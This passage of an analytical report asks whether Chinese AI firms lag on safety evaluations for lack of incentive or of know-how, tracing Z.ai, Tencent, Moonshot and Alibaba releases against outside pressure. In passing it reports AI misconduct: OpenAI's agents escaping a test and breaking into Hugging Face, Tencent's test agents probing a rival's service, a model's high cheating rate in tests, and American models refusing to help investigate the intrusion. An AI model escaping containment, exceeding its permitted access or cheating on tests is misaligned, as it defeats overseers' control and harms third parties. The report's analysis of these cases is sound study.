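Low motivation is an obvious explanation when Chinese companies don't use safety methods that Chinese researchers have developed, but those methods may also be hard to apply to products. A method that works on a model with 7 billion parameters may fail or become too expensive on one a hundred times larger. A company also has to keep its model useful to millions of people with unusual but innocent requests, while an academic team can declare success when a benchmark score improves.

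Triolo also argues that evaluating a frontier model properly takes access to its internal workings and earlier versions, as well as experience with large computing systems, and that institutions that build such models learn things outside testers cannot easily copy. Triolo uses this to explain why the Shanghai AI Laboratory is so capable. But Alibaba and DeepSeek build larger and better models than any university does, so by the same argument they should have more of this expertise. They may lack specialised safety knowledge, but much of that is in the universities' papers. Safe-SAIL and Z.ai's use of SafetyBench show that companies and universities can work together when a company wants to.

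University researchers often lack access to the most advanced models, which makes their methods harder to apply. This is less of an obstacle in China than in the United States because Chinese companies release so many models openly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, did not need Alibaba's permission to retrain Qwen. However, few universities could afford to retrain a flagship model, and open release does not give them the training data or a chance to examine a model before launch. There is little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally require a company to provide either.

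Developers also have fewer technical tools for making open models safe than for closed ones. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher quoted by China Daily, says there is "a pretty rich toolkit" for closed models, but that the main bottlenecks for open ones include risk management and governance as well as unsolved technical problems. Better technical research would therefore solve only part of the problem.

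Western developers show the same gap between research and products. The Future of Life Institute concluded in December 2025 that even the strongest companies in its index lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. TechForge (2026), summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the gap between what models can do and how rigorously developers test them for harm has widened. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of safety research, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

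OpenAI and Anthropic differ in that they employ many safety researchers themselves. OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment on its own reasoning models when it published the method. Researchers inside a company can also put pressure on it by threatening to resign, which a professor in Beijing cannot do to Moonshot. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic are worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

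A university group in China is better compared with one at Princeton or Berkeley than with Anthropic. American academics have also published defences that developers left unused. This comparison suggests that the gap between Chinese research and Chinese products is due more to where the researchers work than to a particular Chinese indifference to safety. The small number of company researchers is ambiguous evidence. A company may hire few of them either because it sees no need or because it does not know whom to hire.

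The evidence that favours the incentive explanation comes mostly from cases with a direct link to a company, such as DeepSeek's silence about V4 after one of its employees called for transparency. Some of the other evidence, such as the late arrival of guard models, repeats what the adoption lags already showed. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 seems generous enough. It would raise the probability that incentives are the main cause from 75% to about 77%.

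Z.ai is a reason not to give incentives more weight. It has the closest university ties of the Chinese developers discussed here, and the Future of Life Institute found it more transparent than its Chinese peers, with "some proactive safety research built into products". We would expect this if safety skills spread mainly through people who know each other. But Z.ai has also had unusual incentives, including its Seoul commitments and its stock market listing. ByteDance's new department could help distinguish the effects of skill and incentives. If it recruits experienced safety researchers and the company's models then improve on problems that no regulator or customer has complained about, missing skill explains more of the shortfall than the evidence so far suggests.

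## When frontier-risk evaluations appeared and what preceded them

Until the summer of 2026, governments, research institutes and non-profits published most frontier-risk evaluations of Chinese models. Then, between August and November, the developers Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba all announced tests or restrictions for their newest models. If incentives are the main cause of the shortfall, these steps should have followed a change in pressure on the companies, whereas if the main cause is a lack of know-how, their timing should have little to do with events in the news.

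### What counts as outside pressure

An evaluation is free of outside pressure if no law requires it, no customer or market demands it, and neither public criticism nor a diplomatic event has drawn attention to the company's safety record in the previous three months. Three months is a reasonable limit because a developer could probably commission, run and publish a set of tests within it. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in three weeks.

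Foreign and domestic pressure need separate records because they work differently. Foreign pressure matters most to companies that want users, investors or partners abroad. Domestic pressure affects all developers, and it often comes with official test questions that make testing cheaper. The two can conflict. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown, and TC260's Framework 3.0 warned about models that refuse instructions. If a company had announced a safety measure that month, foreign governments would have cared a great deal whether it was responding to the American calls or to the framework.

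The table puts developers' steps beside both kinds of pressure. Meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi count as both.

| Date | Evaluations and safeguards | Pressures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a risk framework and test results | Domestic: government-backed AI conference in Shanghai |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek reportedly completes a private evaluation | Foreign: CAISI criticises DeepSeek's models. Domestic: Framework 2.0 warns of catastrophic risks |
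| February 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes new results | None specific |
| June 2026 | None. Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with its weights on launch day | Foreign: American security firms report GLM-5.2's hacking skills |
| July 2026 | None by a developer | Foreign: CAISI publishes its GLM-5.2 assessment and tests Kimi K3 with Britain's institute; news of a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Domestic: Xi calls for secure and controllable AI |
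| August 2026 | Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights (14 August). Tencent releases the Hy4 preview with its weights (28 August) | Foreign: EU begins enforcing its rules for general-purpose models |
| September 2026 | None | Foreign: Anthropic and other American developers call for slower frontier development. Domestic: Framework 3.0. Both: Trump and Xi discuss AI |
| October 2026 | Moonshot limits the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Foreign: SemiAnalysis publishes its disclosure count. Domestic: Tencent reports unexpected behaviour by its agents |
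| November 2026 | Tencent launches Hy4 and publishes a system card. Concordia publishes its DeepSeek assessment. Alibaba adds guardrails | Domestic: plans for a law on AI's full life cycle. Both: Trump and Xi meet again |

None of the steps from August onwards passes the three-month test. That means little by itself, because new warnings came nearly every month from June 2026, so any evaluation would have come soon after a warning, whatever its cause. The quieter year before is more informative, and so are the two companies that released similar models a few weeks apart and handled them differently.

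### A Chinese laboratory had the methods in July 2025

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, deception, and self-replication. It sets a red line for intolerable risk and a yellow line for early warning. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks. The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it in biology and chemistry.

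The tests followed a risk framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, call this a significant step forward, because Chinese testers had previously done little on deception, autonomous AI research or weapons. They still consider the Chinese work far less mature than American and British work. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

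Any Chinese developer could therefore have used the same software and copied a worked example that might already have included results for its own models. Apart from DeepSeek's reported private evaluation, no company took a comparable step until Z.ai did 13 months later. Domestic signals during that time were mild. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it did not require testing. The Shanghai laboratory updated its results in February 2026, this time in five areas, and the companies still published nothing similar.

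The laboratory is state-backed, and it released the framework to coincide with the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where the government was presenting China as a leader in AI governance. So even this evaluation came under some outside pressure, though the pressure was to impress foreign guests rather than to answer criticism.

DeepSeek's absence from the second round of Chinese safety commitments in 2025 now looks like even weaker evidence of low motivation than it first did. A reader who commented on the article by Elmgren and colleagues objects that the second round was only the industry alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader adds that DeepSeek and others had reported in July 2025 on how they had carried out the original commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's missing signature is not evidence of low motivation.

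### Z.ai's two releases, eight weeks apart

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and uploaded the weights the same day, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

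Z.ai built both models on the same base model and got all of GLM-5.3's gains from further training, according to the model card for *GLM-5.3*. The card gives both models' results on CyberGym and two other cyberattack benchmarks. ExploitGym counts the working attacks a model builds, and ExploitBench scores a model's progress towards an attack on hardened software.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
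|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, successes in 869 tasks (two-hour limit) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly two points for a single run of 1,507 tasks. On the other two benchmarks, the model got two to four times better at turning flaws into attacks, which is more worrying. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It had trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at building attacks grew well beyond what the company intended.

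These scores measure only what the model can do. A safety evaluation also needs to measure how often it refuses malicious requests and how easily users can get around its refusals. The card has no findings from the two-week review and no biology tests. Chen had been waiting to see how much Z.ai would disclose with these weights. The company published more than it had for GLM-5.2, but mostly figures that also help sell a coding model.

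Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to give some defenders time to use the model before attackers could download it. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that included the Linux kernel. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the weights once they were released.

Z.ai's decision to delay came a month before the American calls for a slowdown and Framework 3.0, and two months before the disclosure count, so none of these can explain it unless Z.ai anticipated them. It followed several other pressures. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two American security firms had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks. CAISI published its assessment on 17 July, four weeks before the delay.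 By then, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had reported analysts' warnings that Beijing might soon tighten its rules on open models. The EU started enforcing its rules in August, and Washington was considering how to regulate open models.

In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to "encourage open source and openness" but also to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. A company that feared restrictions on open models would have had good reason to show that it could release one carefully, and a two-week delay is an easy way to do that.

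One news story that summer gave Z.ai a reason to keep its safeguards light. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models refused to help. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, took this as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. The headline overstates GLM-5.2's role, since the model only helped analyse the attack, but the story was excellent publicity for a model that doesn't refuse much. Less than three weeks after the article appeared, Z.ai delayed the release of its next model's weights.

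Lack of know-how is a poor explanation for the difference between the two releases. Holding back weights takes no skill. Z.ai's engineers cannot have learned much about testing in eight weeks, and the company's first published cyberattack scores used public benchmarks. The difference is more likely due to the pressure of that summer and Z.ai's own finding that GLM-5.3 was much more dangerous than GLM-5.2.

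### Tencent's change of course

Tencent did not follow Z.ai's example at first. When it released the 770-billion-parameter Hy4 preview and its weights on 28 August, the model card had no safety section. Tencent launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The system card ran to 81 pages and included outside tests for frontier risks. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish such a document.

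Reuters reports that Tencent also filtered the model's training data to remove material on building attacks, reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code) and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. This suits an open-weight model because stripping out its refusals cannot restore knowledge it never had. Someone with the right data could still teach it that knowledge, but this takes more work than removing refusals.

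Filtering could hurt defenders, because a model that has seen little reverse engineering might also be worse at analysing an intruder's code. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to keep some models open, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026). Yao thinks attack and defence are even harder to separate in biology, and wants the whole industry to proceed carefully because Chinese models are now close to American ones.

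InternetUA reports that Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of a raised risk that it would help people hack software. They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. The biology result would be more informative, because Tencent's filter covered cybersecurity and a model trained without much hacking material ought to do badly on hacking tests. Thorbecke does not give the results of the outside tests by Fangcun and Alice.

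For the same launch, Tencent had 213 financial professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judge Hy4 and its rivals blind on 579 tasks. Hy4 came first among the open models. Tencent can evidently recruit outside experts and organise a careful evaluation when the result will help sales, although people who can judge dangerous answers in biology are harder to find.

Tencent faced several pressures between the preview and the finished model: the American calls for a slowdown, Framework 3.0, the disclosure count, and an embarrassing incident of its own. In October it reported that agents it was using to test other companies' models had searched for information on Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. Tencent found no evidence that the agents had chosen the target deliberately, and promised to control their internet access more tightly.

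It is less clear that Tencent started its safety work because of these events. Training a model of this size from scratch usually takes months, so if Tencent filtered the data for all of Hy4's training, it must have decided to do so before September. If it filtered the data only for the later stages, it could have decided in September or October, but the model would have kept whatever it learned about hacking from the earlier data. Tencent could more easily have produced the system card within ten weeks, since outside testers need a nearly finished model and Fangcun works quickly. Tencent may well have planned the filter in the summer and then published much more about its testing because of the autumn's events.

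Tencent restricted the skill that had been in the headlines, but Hy4's announcement promoted another that worries safety researchers. Tencent said the model was moving into the next stage of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to develop better AI, and had already optimised the training infrastructure for smaller models. Framework 3.0 lists AI that improves itself as a risk, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie said it would require international cooperation, but regulators had only just begun to discuss it.

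### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, three months after the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3. In that test, K3 attempted attacks freely but failed to run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. Moonshot therefore faced criticism of its safeguards while its model was still moderately dangerous.

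Reuters and Techkoll both report that Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skill, but neither gives test results, so their reports don't show how much weaker the model became. Moonshot must have had some way to measure this skill to know that it had reduced it, though public benchmarks would have been enough.

Alibaba's steps are the hardest to interpret. Thorbecke reports that it added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba already had a capable guard model in September 2025, so new guardrails in late 2026 are weak evidence of new skills. It also sells access to its models through its cloud business, which is reason enough to keep the best one closed even without safety concerns.

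### How Western evaluations began

The first Western frontier-risk evaluations came closest to being free of outside pressure. OpenAI began asking outside experts to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT made the company famous. The Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. No law required these tests, and no customer had asked for them. OpenAI published the findings in GPT-4's system card in March 2023.

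The formal policies came later and under more pressure. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, a month after the first international AI safety summit. OpenAI has since built tests that run while a frontier model is still training, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. That gives staff time to act on a bad result. Chinese developers' published tests have mostly come at launch or afterwards.

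In 2022 OpenAI had no established evaluation method to copy, and it and its testers worked out much of their approach as they went along. In 2025 Chinese developers could draw on published system cards, free software and an example from Shanghai. If a lack of methods were enough to stop a company, it should have stopped OpenAI more surely than Alibaba or Tencent. But OpenAI also had staff who had thought about these risks for years, an advantage that documents cannot supply. Those people also worried about the risks, so their skill and their motivation are hard to separate.

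xAI's record looks more like the Chinese one. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Outside testers had found that Grok 4's ability to carry out complete cyberattacks was below that of a human professional. Despite its resources, xAI published only after criticism. Late evaluations that follow pressure are therefore common among developers that did not start out with a strong interest in safety, wherever they are based.

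### Pressure, danger and skill

Z.ai and Tencent each changed how they released their models within ten weeks, which is too short for a large company to build a safety team from nothing. This suggests that a lack of skill was not the main obstacle. The order of events is weaker evidence that outside pressure caused the changes, because increasingly dangerous models could have prompted both the criticism and the companies' response. GLM-5.2's hacking ability alarmed American researchers, and Z.ai was surprised by GLM-5.3's.

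Whether Z.ai acted because of danger or criticism makes little difference in the adoption rule, since both raise B. It matters more for what foreign governments should do. If Z.ai acted because of what it found in its own model, the same thing should happen at other companies as their models improve, with or without pressure from abroad. Tencent's open release of its preview, two weeks after Z.ai had shown the alternative, is a reason to doubt that.

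The focus on cyberattacks also fits the incentive explanation. Every measure that Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent announced dealt with cyberattacks, the subject of the summer's incidents, and only Tencent said much about biology. But public benchmarks for cyberattacks are plentiful and expertise is easy to hire, so a company short of know-how would also start there.

The use of outside testers is the best evidence that some skill was missing. Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework and assessed DeepSeek, and Fangcun tested models from both DeepSeek and Tencent. Experienced testers are probably scarce if large companies rely on the same few groups. But OpenAI and xAI also used outsiders, so the practice doesn't show that the Chinese companies couldn't do the work themselves. The shortage may matter more as incentives to test grow. If all nine companies wanted a full assessment of every flagship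 before release, a handful of small groups could not keep up, and know-how would then limit how much testing got done.

The companies also watched each other. Tencent's restriction followed Moonshot's by a few weeks, and DeepSeek's risk policy appeared after both, so these steps should count as two or three independent observations at most. As a rough guess, the sequence is 1.3 times as likely if incentives are the main cause as if a lack of know-how is, which would raise the probability of the incentive explanation from 77% to about 81%.
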